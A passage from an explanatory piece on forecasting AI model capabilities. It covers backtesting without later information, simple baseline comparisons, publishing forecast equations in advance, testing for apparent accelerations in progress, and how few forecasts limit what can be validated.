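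A fair backtest also excludes later information about the predictors. A forecaster using the capability index must use the score predicted at the time, because a model that does not exist yet has no score. The same applies to the three abilities in Ruan and colleagues' equation. Their test on larger models used those models' actual benchmark results, so it shows that the equation can translate known abilities into a task score, but not that anyone could have forecast the abilities. For item response theory, the researcher must estimate the item difficulties without the later models' answers.

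Each method should beat two simple baselines, one that predicts the next model will score the same as the last and one that extends the trend by date. Forecasters should also publish their equations and ranges before new models come out, as Ruan and colleagues did, because it is easy to find a formula that fits known results.

Signs of a sudden change in pace need separate testing. Ho and colleagues simulated progress that doubled in speed, and with moderate noise they could usually detect the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, their method still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. An apparent jump in models' ability to name a text's author would be a reason to test more texts and models before changing the forecast.

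Several years of data may still provide few tests of a forecasting method. If a method makes six forecasts with correct 95% ranges and independent errors, all six results will fall inside the ranges 74% of the time. But if the ranges are too narrow and each contains the result only 80% of the time, all six results will still fall inside them 26% of the time.
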